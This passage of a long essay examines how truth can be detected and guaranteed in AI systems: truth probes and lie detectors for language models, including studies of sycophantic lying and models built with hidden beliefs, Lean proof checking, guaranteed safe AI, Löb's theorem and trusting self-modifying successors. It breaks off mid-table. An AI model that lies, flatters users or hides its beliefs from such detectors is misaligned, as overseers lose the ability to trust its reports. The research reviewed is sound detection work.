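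Burns and colleagues also tried a method with no consistency rule, which takes the difference between the activations for "Yes" and "No" and finds the direction in which these differences vary most. It scored 70.1%, against 71.2% for the method with the rule. So most of the accuracy came from the pairs, which made truth the most prominent remaining difference in those datasets. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly points out that the normalisation step removes the most prominent feature, but the next most prominent need not be knowledge.

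More axioms might exclude the banana feature, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that they would exclude the feature that tracks Alice's opinion. A sensible person's beliefs are also mostly consistent, and representing what many different people believe would help a model predict internet text. Burns and colleagues' test with conjunctions has the same limitation, because a feature that tracks what the pharmacists accept could also pass it.

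### Later methods without labels

More recent methods have had better results by using the whole model instead of a small probe. Wen and colleagues proposed one called internal coherence maximization in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). The version for large datasets works like this:

1. The pretrained model labels all the examples, and the program changes labels that contradict one another.
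2. The program splits the examples into groups, keeping logically related ones together.
3. For each group, it trains a copy of the model on the labels of all the other groups and has this copy relabel the group.
4. It removes any new contradictions, merges the groups, trains the model on the result, and repeats from step 2.

The method keeps the labels that a model can predict from the rest. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this method and several related ones have matched the performance of models trained on correct labels, a much stronger result than CCS achieved. But the paper describes the full process as semi-supervised, since the model had already learned from a huge amount of human text. This earlier training is what favours true labels over other consistent ones.

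That may be good enough for most subjects. Metronidazole is harder because thousands of web pages repeat the label's warning. "The label warns against alcohol" is at least as easy to predict from one drug to the next as "the drug interacts with alcohol", so the procedure could pick out the first instead of the second without any sign of the error.

### Where truth directions hold up

Researchers have also continued to train probes on labelled statements. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported truth directions that carried over from one kind of statement to another. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their published results with those of a classifier that has only the wording of the statements. After training on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, the wording classifier judged 49% of statements about Spanish–English translations correctly, which is about chance.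 The probes judged 97% correctly, so they must have picked up something that number comparisons and translations share. But when the training data contained only "larger than" and the test only "smaller than", the wording classifier got every answer wrong, and the probe on a 13-billion-parameter model got 93% wrong. The probe on a 70-billion-parameter model got 55% right.

Poulis and colleagues show that such failures depend on which layer is probed. They trained a separate probe at every layer of four small models. In the 32-layer model they report on most fully, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect by layer 8, but at that layer it misclassified nearly every negated statement. "The city of Boston is not in Australia" is true, but a probe that had only learned whether a city and a country belong together would classify it as false. By the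 middle layers, the probes classified negated statements well. Researchers who study a single layer could therefore conclude that the model has a general truth direction or that it doesn't, depending on the layer they choose.

A probe's performance also depends on the task. Poulis and colleagues measure it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Probes did well on single facts, on negations, and on two facts joined by "and". They did much worse on statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Even a probe trained on these statements reached only about 0.75, and performance began to drop as soon as the list had three cities. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored about 0.65 on sums with three.

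A probe may score poorly here because the model stores the answer in a form that a linear probe can't read, or because the model never computed it. Small models often miscount, and Poulis and colleagues leave comparing the probes with the models' own performance to future work. Burns and colleagues had pointed out that a probe can succeed only if the model is actively evaluating the statement.

Instructions can change whether a probe trained on one kind of statement works on another. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the truth directions were quite different. Probes trained on arithmetic had mostly failed on facts about cities, but with the question added they classified the simpler facts almost perfectly. Probes trained without the question often failed when it was present. A hospital that trained its probe on statements alone would therefore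 have to retest it on the questions doctors type.

### When the model is lying

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained on any one of these also worked well on the other four. The probes did little better than chance on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

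To collect examples of sycophantic lying, Ying and colleagues asked the model a science question, then asked it again after adding a biography in which the user claimed expertise and stated an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the switch as a lie. I'm not sure all of these switches are lies. A person who heard a mathematician with a PhD disagree might sincerely change their mind. If the model did the same, a probe that correctly detected its new belief would not mark the answer as false.

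For the other kind of lying, the model was told to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues then counted *true* statements as the lies, because they violated what the user expected. A probe for literal truth should get these labels almost exactly backwards and score near 0. The probes instead scored near chance, which suggests that they detect neither literal truth nor honesty in that setting.

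Yet a single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a model contains many truth directions, ranging from very general to specific to one subject, and that training on one subject finds a mixture of them. Their spectrum hypothesis explains why earlier researchers found both good and bad transfer. A probe fails to transfer because its training missed the general direction, not because none exists. But Ying and colleagues needed labelled examples of each kind of lie to find the general direction, and they warn that a broadly trained probe may still miss new kinds of deception.

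Their results also show a conflict between two of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, uniformity and use. In a smaller Llama model, they added truth directions to the activations while the model processed 1,024 factual questions. Most of the subject-specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for right answers over wrong ones, but the general direction slightly reduced it. So the direction that best meets the uniformity standard did worse on use. The effects were small, and the general direction partly reflected sycophancy, which had little to do with these questions.

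*Social Priors* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It fitted a single-direction probe on Qwen3-32B, using statements about cities and translations, and applied it unchanged to 15 further-trained versions of the model. On 200 new statements, the AUROC was between 0.94 and 1.00 in every version. This doesn't contradict Ying and colleagues, because these were plain statements and not lies. The performance might still be too weak for a hospital, because at a threshold that let through only 1% of false statements, the probe recognised just half of the true ones in the median model.

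The best test of a lie detector would use models whose beliefs the experimenter knows. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) built 13 models with hidden beliefs and confirmed these beliefs from the reasoning that the models wrote before answering. Across 31 ordinary models instructed to lie, probes worked better on more capable models, but they performed much worse on the 13 models with hidden beliefs. A second language model that read the written reasoning did much better than the probes on these 13, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in such reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

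### True, false and neither

A probe with only two labels has to classify "Alumil is indicated for the treatment of reticers" as true or false, even though both names are made up. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a probe with a third category, "neither", which outperformed earlier probes across sixteen models. They also found that truth and falsehood are not simply opposite ends of one direction, so a low truth score doesn't necessarily mean that the model treats the statement as false. In the hospital example, this corresponds to the difference between "no" and "unknown" in Levesque's ASK.

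Someone still has to decide which statements to label as true in the training data. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, measured how much that decision matters. They trained the three-way probe with the usual labels, then retrained it on the same activations with some of the "neither" statements labelled "true". The table gives the share of actually true statements whose classification changed, across all sixteen models.

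| Counted as true in retraining | Cities | Medical uses of drugs | Definitions of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up names | 4.8% | 12.2% | 40.6% |
| Fiction | 1.1% | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| Random activations | 2.8% | 4.2% | 7.3% |

Changing the labels on statements with made-up names changed the probe's results for about one in eight true medical statements. Made-up names had the largest effect because their activations lie close to those of real facts, whereas fiction forms a separate group. Dies and colleagues see the changes as a weakness in how the models represent truth. I think that is only part of the explanation. The new labels train the probe to find a different property, roughly "true or unfamiliar", so its boundary ought to move, and random activations alone changed 4.2% of the medical results.

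### Jansma's diagonal argument

Suppose the hospital solved all these problems and had a probe that was right about every drug. It still couldn't be right about every sentence. Jansma, in *Truth is not a direction*, applies the reasoning of Tarski's undefinability theorem to the following sentence, which we can call D:

"The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."

D is false if the probe classifies it as true, and true if the probe classifies it as false, so the probe gets D wrong either way. This applies to any probe, linear or not, as long as the language has the means to name the probe and describe its output, as English does.

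An actual probe computes a number for D, and anyone who looks at the number can work out whether D is true. The probe is wrong about D, but there is no paradox. More training can't remove this kind of mistake, because a new probe would have its own version of D.

Jansma tried this with Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, and a probe trained on 120 labelled sentences. The probe classified 94% of 36 further sentences correctly, but its scores for sentences like D followed no clear pattern. The probe scored "This sentence is written in English" accurately, so self-reference alone wasn't the cause. Jansma presents the experiment only as an illustration.

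Allowing scores between 0 and 1 gives the ordinary liar sentence a consistent value, 1/2, but "This sentence has a truth score less than 0.5" still has no consistent score. Christiano and colleagues handle such sentences with reflective probabilities, which leave a system slightly uncertain about the exact probabilities it assigns. This solution isn't available for a probe, because anyone can print its exact score.

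I think this limitation matters little in practice. No doctor needs a reading of D, and the hospital can choose not to apply the probe to sentences that mention the probe, just as a typed truth predicate doesn't apply to sentences that contain it. Jansma also expects probes to remain useful for detecting misbehaviour. The probe's ordinary errors in the experiment are more worrying for a hospital, because they were all on arithmetic sentences, such as "five times seven is thirty-five", and hospitals use arithmetic to calculate doses.

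The argument also concerns truth, while Herrmann and Levinstein want to measure belief. Suppose a probe outputs TRUE when the model believes a sentence and FALSE otherwise. If the model doesn't believe D, the probe outputs FALSE, which makes D true, so the model fails to believe a true sentence. If the model believes D, the probe outputs TRUE, which makes D false, so the model has a false belief. In both cases the probe correctly reports whether the model believes D, and the mistake about D is the model's. Jansma's argument therefore doesn't rule out a perfect probe for belief.

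## Verifying the system by proof, and what the proof leaves to trust

Probes and tests cover only the questions that someone thought to try. The hospital wants a guarantee for every case, for example that the system never recommends a dosing schedule that takes a patient over a safe limit. That requires a mathematical proof with thousands of steps, which no pharmacist will read, so a program has to check it.

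### How a proof checker accepts a statement

Lean is a programming language that people also use to write mathematics. It treats a statement as a type, or kind of data, and a proof of that statement as a piece of data of that type, called a proof term. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. So the function that takes a pair (a, b) and returns (b, a) is a proof of "if A and B, then B and A".

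Lean's kernel, a fairly small program, works out the type of a proof term and compares it with the statement. People rarely write these terms by hand. They use search programs called tactics, or ask an AI. Mistakes by either don't matter, because the kernel rejects a term of the wrong type.

The kernel accepts axioms without proof. Most mathematics in Lean uses three standard ones: a form of the axiom of choice, and two principles about when statements or grouped objects count as equal. A command lists the axioms behind any theorem, so if the designer had added "Metronidazole interacts with alcohol" as an axiom, it would appear in the list for every theorem that used it. The same command shows whether a proof relies on "sorry", a placeholder that lets people leave a gap and fill it later.

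Anyone who has the code can repeat these checks. In *New Member*, Washburn (2025) announced a 9,250-line Lean proof of a famous problem in physics, with no added axioms and no "sorry". Washburn also posted the code, so readers could run Lean on it instead of relying on that description.

A bug in the kernel could let a false statement through, so people also run separate checkers. In August 2026, Claude wrote a proof with 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, for which Anthropic lists the three standard axioms and two external checkers. One of the checkers, nanoda, is an independent version of the kernel, so a bug would go unnoticed only if it affected both programs in the same way. For a proof of this kind, a kernel bug is probably the smallest risk to the hospital.

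### Whether the theorem is the one that was meant

The kernel compares a proof with a formal statement. It can't compare the formal statement with what the designer had in mind.

Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and a subtraction that would go below 0 gives 0, so 1,000 − 1,500 = 0. Suppose the designer writes "no patient exceeds the daily limit" as "the limit minus the amount taken is at least 0". Lean will accept a one-line proof that this holds for every possible patient, including one who has taken 1,500 mg against a limit of 1,000 mg.

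Experts make such mistakes too. People wrote the formal statements of the 488 problems in miniF2F, a benchmark for theorem-proving programs drawn mostly from mathematics competitions. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) reports discrepancies between the formal and informal statements of more than half of the problems. The best published systems had reported 97% accuracy at translating problems into Lean and 69% at proving the formal versions. If failures at the two steps were independent, about 67% of problems would pass both, but the combined process got only about 36% right. With corrected statements, the best result was 70%. Models have improved greatly since then, but improving the prover doesn't correct errors in the formal statements.

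The largest public test of this problem so far is a machine-checked proof that OpenAI announced in October 2026. The announced result was that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts reviewed the proof and described the hard question as "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the construction passed them. In early November, they were still checking that the definitions in the Lean code matched the standard ones and that the formal argument matched the informal one.

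A formal statement about this theory could be too weak. *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, the official description of the prize problem by Jaffe and Witten, requires a "non-trivial" theory that satisfies certain general axioms. But a free field, which is a theory of particles that never interact, also satisfies such axioms. A theorem stating only that some theory satisfies them would therefore be true but irrelevant to the strong force.

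Someone also has to choose the axioms. Another project constructed the free field in Lean and, following a textbook by Glimm and Jaffe, defined a quantum field theory as a probability measure with five properties. The blog post *Formalization of QFT?* asks why the project used this definition, since the original paper by Osterwalder and Schrader puts its conditions on a set of functions and doesn't mention measures. Lean could check a proof that one definition implies the other, but a physicist would still have to choose between them.

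In September 2026 OpenAI proved, with about 230,000 lines of Lean, that the Navier–Stokes equations allow a fluid under an external force to develop a singularity in finite time. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records a dispute about whether the formal statement matches the informal one. The notes add that the Millennium Prize problem concerns fluids without such a force, and that the forced version is expected to be much easier. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the published claim is narrower than the one in the announcement.

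How much a theorem about forced fluids proves depends heavily on which forces it allows. We can pick almost any smooth flow of an incompressible fluid, put it into the equations, and call whatever is left over "the force". The flow then solves the equations by definition. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) describes a related OpenAI result, on fluids that can carry out any computation, whose proof uses this trick. The hard part is showing that the resulting force is well behaved.

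Lean has checked only some of the lemmas for that result, and only companion results for a theorem on how many extra electrons an atom can hold. A manuscript can therefore come with a correct Lean proof even though Lean has never checked its main theorem.

The length of a proof matters much less than the length of the statement it proves. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge produced with Claude in November 2026, is about 17 million lines long. But the hypothesis is only that every zero of the zeta function, apart from a known list of exceptions, has real part 1/2. To know what the theorem means, a reader has to check only that statement and the definitions behind it.

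A reader has more to check in the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by engineers and mathematicians, produced a proof of about 43.1 million lines in 24 days. To confirm that the statement proved is the classification, someone must check the definition of each group or family on the list.

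The hospital can test a statement before relying on it, as the committee did. For the dose limit, the designer could try to prove in Lean that a patient who has taken 1,500 mg is over a limit of 1,000 mg. The attempt would fail and reveal the problem with subtraction. As with Tarski's T-sentences, people who write such tests must understand what the statement should mean, but they don't need to know how to prove it.

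### Whether the model fits the world

A faithful formal statement about patients is still a statement about a mathematical model of patients. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to make that model explicit. Their framework requires:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
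- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The guarantee can also be a bound on the probability of harm.

Here is a small medical version with invented numbers. In the world model, each dose raises the concentration of a drug in the blood by 12 mg per litre, and the body clears half of the drug in the eight hours before the next dose. The specification requires the concentration never to exceed 40 mg per litre. The verifier can prove this by induction. The first peak is 12. If one peak is at most 24, the next is at most 24/2 + 12 = 24. So no peak exceeds 24.

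A patient with liver disease might need 24 hours to clear half of the drug. About 79% would then remain after eight hours, and the peaks would rise towards 12/(1 − 0.794), or about 58. This patient would be well over the limit, even though the proof is still valid.

A better model would let r stand for the fraction of the drug that remains after eight hours. The peaks then never exceed 12/(1 − r), which is at most 40 if r is at most 0.7. The hospital still has to measure r in each patient, and the proof assumes that r stays constant, that patients take their doses on time, and that the laboratory's results are right.

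Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that this gap is too wide for proofs to rule out the dangers people worry about most. Proving that an AI system won't contribute to a biological attack, for instance, would require a model of human biology far more detailed than any that exists, and precise data about the starting conditions. Dickson also points out that anyone can recheck a mathematical proof on their own computer, but to check a guarantee about a physical machine, someone has to inspect the machine.

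One reply is that a safety model can be incomplete as long as it errs on the side of caution. The condition that r is at most 0.7 covers many patients without modeling any patient's liver. This works when engineers know which assumptions are cautious and can bound the few quantities that matter. It is hard to see what the corresponding bound would be for a system that advises millions of people on any subject.

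Work since 2024 has gone furthest in software, where the thing to be modelled is already a formal object. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), whose team included Dalrymple's co-author Max Tegmark, tested language models on 12,504 formal specifications, each requiring code and a proof that the code met it. The models succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean and 82% in Dafny, a language designed for verified programs. Those rates are out of date, and AI has since made proofs much easier to produce. But the benchmark supplied the specifications, and its tasks didn't require a model of anything outside the software, such as a patient.

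Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency budgeted £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop tools for the wider proposal. Bengio, another co-author, has taken a different approach with the Predictor, which would learn its causal models from data. This is more practical for subjects like medicine, but it relies on the assumption of realizability instead of a world model that people can read.

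### Löb's theorem

Even if the hospital accepts the kernel, the specification and the world model, it may want the system to certify its own reasoning by proving that whatever the system proves is true. Logicians call this statement the theory's soundness principle. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem shows why a consistent system cannot prove this principle about itself.

Let T be a theory that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Using code numbers, arithmetic can express "T proves φ", which we abbreviate as □φ. Three facts about it hold for any φ and ψ:

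- (a) If T proves φ, then T proves □φ. T can verify any actual proof.
- (b) T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). T can show that its theorems are closed under inference.
- (c) T proves □φ → □□φ. T can prove fact (a) about itself.

By Löb's theorem, if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. To prove the theorem, we assume that T proves □φ → φ and reason as follows.

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence θ such that T proves θ ↔ (□θ → φ). This sentence is equivalent to "If T proves me, then φ."
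2. T proves θ → (□θ → φ), which is half of line 1.
3. By (a), T proves □(θ → (□θ → φ)).
4. By (b), used twice, T proves □θ → (□□θ → □φ).
5. By (c), T proves □θ → □□θ. Together with line 4, this gives □θ → □φ.
6. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ. With line 5, this gives □θ → φ.
7. Line 6 is the right-hand side of the equivalence in line 1, so T proves θ.
8. By (a), T proves □θ.
9. From lines 6 and 8, T proves φ.

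In the hospital example, let φ be "Metronidazole is safe with alcohol." If the system could prove "If this system proves φ, then φ holds", it could also prove φ, without any evidence about the drug.

If T proved its own soundness principle, it would prove the case where φ is "0 = 1", which is □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, it would then prove 0 = 1, so a consistent T can't prove its own soundness principle. It can't even prove this single case, which amounts to the statement that T is consistent, and this gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

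A KD45 system can consistently believe every instance of this principle about its own beliefs if its language has no sentence like θ. This doesn't help a system whose beliefs are the theorems of T, because the language of T does have such a sentence.

T can still be reliable despite Löb's theorem. People can have good reasons to trust T, and a stronger theory can prove that T is sound, as the compositional truth axioms do for Peano arithmetic. Even if T proved its own soundness, a doubter would learn nothing from the proof, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including its own soundness principle.

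### Trusting a successor

The limit becomes a practical problem when a system has to approve its own replacement. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) considers an agent that acts only after proving in T that the action is good. The agent has to decide whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule.

The old agent can prove that whenever the new one acts, T proves that the action is good. To approve the design, the old agent must conclude that the action is good, and for that it needs □φ → φ, where φ is the statement that the action is good. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this implication only for actions it can already prove good. It would have to work through the new agent's decisions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a faster agent.

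The agent could use a hierarchy of theories instead. Let T₀ be T, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ together with the soundness principle for Tₙ. An agent that reasons in T₅ can approve a successor that reasons in T₄, because T₅ contains the statement that T₄ is sound. That successor can approve one that reasons in T₃, and so on down to T₀, where an agent can't approve any successor this way. Starting at a higher level, even an infinite one, only delays this, because any descending sequence of levels is finite. Each successor also has a weaker theory than the agent that built it, which is odd for self-improvement.

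Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe several ways to avoid running out of levels, all with drawbacks. A system that trusts its successors too much can also fall into what Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose the hospital's system must eventually send a safety warning, and it trusts tomorrow's version completely. Today's version can reason that tomorrow's will act only in ways that ensure the warning gets sent, so it doesn't need to send the warning itself. If every version reasons like this, no version ever sends the warning.

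Some systems can rely on less than proof. A logical inductor, for example, trusts its own future prices only approximately. The hospital could also keep the old kernel and require the new system to attach a proof to each recommendation for the kernel to check. Nobody would then need a general theorem about the new system. This works only for recommendations that come with proofs, and each proof still relies on T, the specification and the world model.

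The people in charge also can't end the regress by appealing to a stronger theory. In 2019 Mario Carneiro proved that Lean's logic, as it then stood, is consistent if standard set theory plus certain axioms about very large infinite sets is consistent. This is useful because mathematicians have studied those axioms for decades without finding a contradiction. But someone who doubts Lean's consistency can hardly be more confident in the assumptions behind the proof.

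### Two applications to AI

Angshul Majumdar uses these theorems in two papers to draw broad conclusions about AI. Majumdar (2026), in *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, considers a series of ever larger systems, each of which can solve every task the one before it could. A system's capability is the probability that it can solve a task drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The main theorem is that the gain in capability from each system to the next must approach 0.

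This is correct, because a quantity that never falls and can't exceed 1 can't keep growing by a fixed amount. But the theorem gives no rate. A series of systems could solve 1% of tasks for the first million steps and 99% from then on without violating it, so it can't be used to determine whether returns are diminishing now. It also assumes that people keep asking for the same mix of tasks as systems improve.

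A second theorem does bound the gains in prediction, using the prior weight of hypotheses too complex for the current system. However, the paper measures each predictor by its expected loss, calculated from the predictor's own probabilities. As with the expected Brier score, a predictor can improve on this measure by becoming more confident of something false.

The paper's section on logic starts from J. Barkley Rosser's version of Gödel's theorem. If a system's reasoning follows a consistent theory of the kind described above, there is a sentence that the theory neither proves nor refutes. Majumdar concludes that the system can't solve the task of deciding that sentence. As written, this doesn't follow, because the tasks the system solves by proof are only some of the tasks it solves, and it might solve this one another way.

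The conclusion would follow if the system could settle logical questions only by proof from its theory. Even then, a larger system might prove the sentence its predecessor could not settle, but fail to settle another. The argument gives no reason to think that users would often ask about such sentences.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of what people can do intellectually. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines it by nine axioms, all relative to a distribution of tasks, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. The breadth axiom, for example, requires the agent to reach a given standard on all but a small share δ of tasks. It follows almost directly that the same agent can count as AGI for one mix of tasks and not for another. This is a reasonable point about vague claims, and it applies equally to calling the hospital's system "95%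 accurate" without specifying the questions.

Majumdar also states that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can destroy the property. The proof adds tasks that the agent fails, and it works only if their share is larger than δ. For example, if the breadth axiom allows failure on 5% of tasks and the agent fails on 1%, shifting at most 4% of the probability cannot break the axiom. The proof of the robustness theorem has a similar gap. It counts any failure as a violation, although the axiom allows some, so it works only when the allowed share is 0.

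The most ambitious claim is that no program can certify AGI. Majumdar relies on Rice's theorem, under which no program can take the code of any program and always decide correctly whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem covers programs that may run forever, but the agents in the paper have limited budgets, and the paper doesn't show that the theorem applies to them.

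A certifier could often settle whether an agent satisfies the breadth axiom by testing it directly. Suppose the agent and the tasks involve no randomness, every run ends within the budget, and a program can calculate how probable each task is. The certifier can then run the agent on enough tasks to cover 99.9% of the probability. This gives the success rate to within 0.1 percentage points, which is enough to settle whether the agent satisfies the axiom unless its rate is that close to the required one.

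Even where Rice's theorem applies, it rules out only a certifier that is right about *every* agent. A certifier that may also answer "don't know" can be correct every time it answers "yes" or "no". Lean works this way for mathematical statements, and people use it to verify particular programs.

The paper restates the result in the style of Tarski, claiming that no sound theory has a formula it can prove of exactly the agents that count as AGI. The argument relies on searching in parallel for a proof that an agent qualifies and a proof that it doesn't. But if an agent falls short, the assumption guarantees only that there is no proof that it qualifies. There may be no proof that it falls short either, in which case the search never ends and doesn't provide the decision procedure the argument requires.

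Majumdar infers that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, is "ill-posed" if it relies on systems certifying their own generality. Majumdar also infers that forecasts of when AGI will arrive are category errors. The first inference would need a proof that self-improvement requires a universal certifier. A system could instead test a new version on a large sample of tasks, or prove one property of one successor, as engineers do with ordinary software. The second inference applies to forecasts that don't specify the tasks, and forecasters can avoid the error by naming the tasks and the standard of success.

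## When circularity is harmful and when it is not

Some kinds of circularity make a design unworkable, while others are harmless. When a system is tested on a sample of questions, someone has to mark the answers, and the marker relies on sources that other people checked against further sources. Defining "true" raises a similar worry, because we may be unable to apply the definition without already judging things to be true.

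### Frege's regress

The logician Gottlob Frege argued that every definition of truth is circular. If "true" means "corresponds to reality", then to decide whether the metronidazole entry is true, we must decide whether it corresponds to reality. According to Frege, this means deciding whether it is *true* that it corresponds, which raises the same question again. Any other definition would have the same problem, because we would have to decide whether it was true that the entry had the features the definition required.

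Kim (2021), in *Frege’s Choice*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. Suppose truth has a definition of the form "x is true if and only if x has feature Δ".
2. Then truth is a property that statements have or lack.
3. If truth is a property, accepting x as true consists in accepting as true another statement, "x is true".
4. Accepting "x is true" as true then consists in accepting "'x is true' is true", and so on without end.
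5. The series never reaches anything that accepting x finally consists in. Since people do accept statements, truth has no such definition.

The argument depends on line 3. Heck and May point out in *The Birth of Semantics* that someone can surely wonder whether 5 is a prime number without raising any question about truth. If we couldn't, a regress would threaten whether or not truth had a definition. They trace line 3 to Frege's view that every judgement is a judgement of truth, and whether the regress is vicious depends on how we understand that view.

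Michael Dummett took Frege to assume that before judging that a drug interacts with alcohol, one must decide whether it is true that it does. Each judgement would then require an earlier one, and this regress would be vicious. In *Why Frege Thought It to Be “Probable” That Truth Is Indefinable*, Stepanians (2003) replies that the assumption is absurd, because it would make all judgement impossible, and that Frege held something incompatible with it. For Frege, judging that the drug interacts with alcohol and judging that it is true that it does are one act under two descriptions, so there is no series of judgements to complete. The regress is also harmless if accepting a statement merely commits us to accepting that it is true, since we can have endlessly many commitments without working through them.

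Kim defends the regress against the reply that there is only one act. Frege thought that *if* truth were a property, "the thought that snow is white is true" would differ from "snow is white", because the first would be about a thought and the second about snow. But Kim also shows that line 3 depends on Frege's view that judging that a thing has a property consists in accepting a thought as true. The philosopher Peter Hanks holds instead that attributing a property to a thing is the basic act. On his account, we can attribute an interaction to metronidazole directly, so the regress never starts.

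One program might evaluate the row INT(metronidazole, alcohol) by looking up what happened in patients, while another evaluates any sentence by first calling itself on the sentence "That sentence is true". The second program never returns an answer, because each call requires another. A definition in Tarski's style works like the first program because its clause for INT mentions drugs and not truth, so I don't think the regress is a reason to avoid such definitions.

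Another defect of definitions of truth, according to Stepanians, is that they don't help anyone find anything out. If knowledge is justified true belief, we can divide the question "Does she know it?" into smaller ones, such as whether she believes it and whether she has a justification. If we try this with "Is it true?", each smaller question is again about whether something is true. Frege compared the person who attempts it to a man on a treadmill, whose every step up sinks back to where it began. This does apply to the hospital, where a pharmacist can learn from a definition of "interacts" to look at enzymes and blood tests, but gets no help with the original question about metronidazole from a definition of "true".

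Heck and May also conclude that judging a statement can't consist in attaching the word "true" to it. An actor who says on stage "It is true that 5 is prime" has asserted nothing. Similarly, a database that stores the string "It is true that metronidazole interacts with alcohol" as something a manufacturer wrote has not accepted the claim, so it needs a separate way to mark the claims it does accept.

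### Leaving truth undefined

Davidson (1996) reaches a similar view with a different argument in *The Folly of Trying to Define Truth*. He argues that truth, belief, cause and action are among our most elementary concepts, so we shouldn't expect to define them with simpler ones. We can still learn about them by working out how they are related. He thinks Tarski's definitions don't count against this, because each covers one language and none specifies what truth in all those languages has in common.

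Davidson proposes keeping Tarski's clauses but leaving "true" undefined, then testing the resulting theory against what speakers do. He follows Frank Ramsey's treatment of probability. Nobody can observe a degree of belief, but Ramsey showed how to work out a person's degrees of belief and desires together from their choices, if those choices are consistent enough. For the hospital, one clause might be "INT(x, y) is true if and only if x and y together endanger patients." If the curators regularly enter pairs of drugs with a measurable but harmless effect, the clause is wrong about their language. To discover this, the designer must know which effects are harmless and assume that most entries are sensible. The designer therefore uses true beliefs about drugs to find out what the entries mean.

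Deflationists agree that truth has no informative definition, but they think this is because it has no hidden nature, not because it is deep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) illustrates this with two truths. "Caracas is the capital of Venezuela" is true because of political history, and "The earth revolves around the sun" is true because of physics. Deflationists say nothing further explains why both are true. Horwich (1998) argues in *Truth* that the word "true" exists to meet a logical need. If I trust Oscar about food but didn't catch what he said, I can still believe "What Oscar said is true". If I later learn he said that eels are good, I can conclude that they are.

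Horwich's theory consists of the unproblematic instances of "The proposition that p is true if and only if p". Davidson objects that nobody can understand these instances without first understanding the sentences in them, and that understanding a sentence already involves the concept of truth. Horwich lists a version of this objection and compares the problem to one equation with two unknowns. If T-sentences explain what "true" means, and truth conditions explain what the other words mean, each explanation depends on the other. Horwich tries to avoid this circle by explaining meaning through how people use words, but Davidson doubts that anyone has a serious idea of how to do that without the concept of truth.

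I don't think the designer needs to decide who is right. The circle between truth and meaning would be harmful if the designer had no other way to understand either. But the curators already understand "interacts with alcohol" well enough to disagree about it, and that understanding makes the T-sentence for metronidazole meaningful.

### Circular definitions that have content

Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap accept that truth is circular but argue that a circular definition can still be meaningful. *The Revision Theory of Truth* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1995) sets out their theory, in which the T-sentences together define truth, but the meaning of "true" is a rule for improving guesses. We guess which sentences are true, use that guess to work out the truth value of every sentence, and take the results as the next guess.

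The first four entries below come from the encyclopedia's example, with new numbers. The starting guess is arbitrary.

| Entry | Guess | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21. Entry 22 is true or entry 23 is true. | false | true | true | true | true |
| 22. Entry 21 is true. | true | false | true | true | true |
| 23. Entry 21 is not true. | false | true | false | false | false |
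| 24. Entry 24 is not true. | false | true | false | true | false |
| 25. Entry 25 is true. | false | false | false | false | false |

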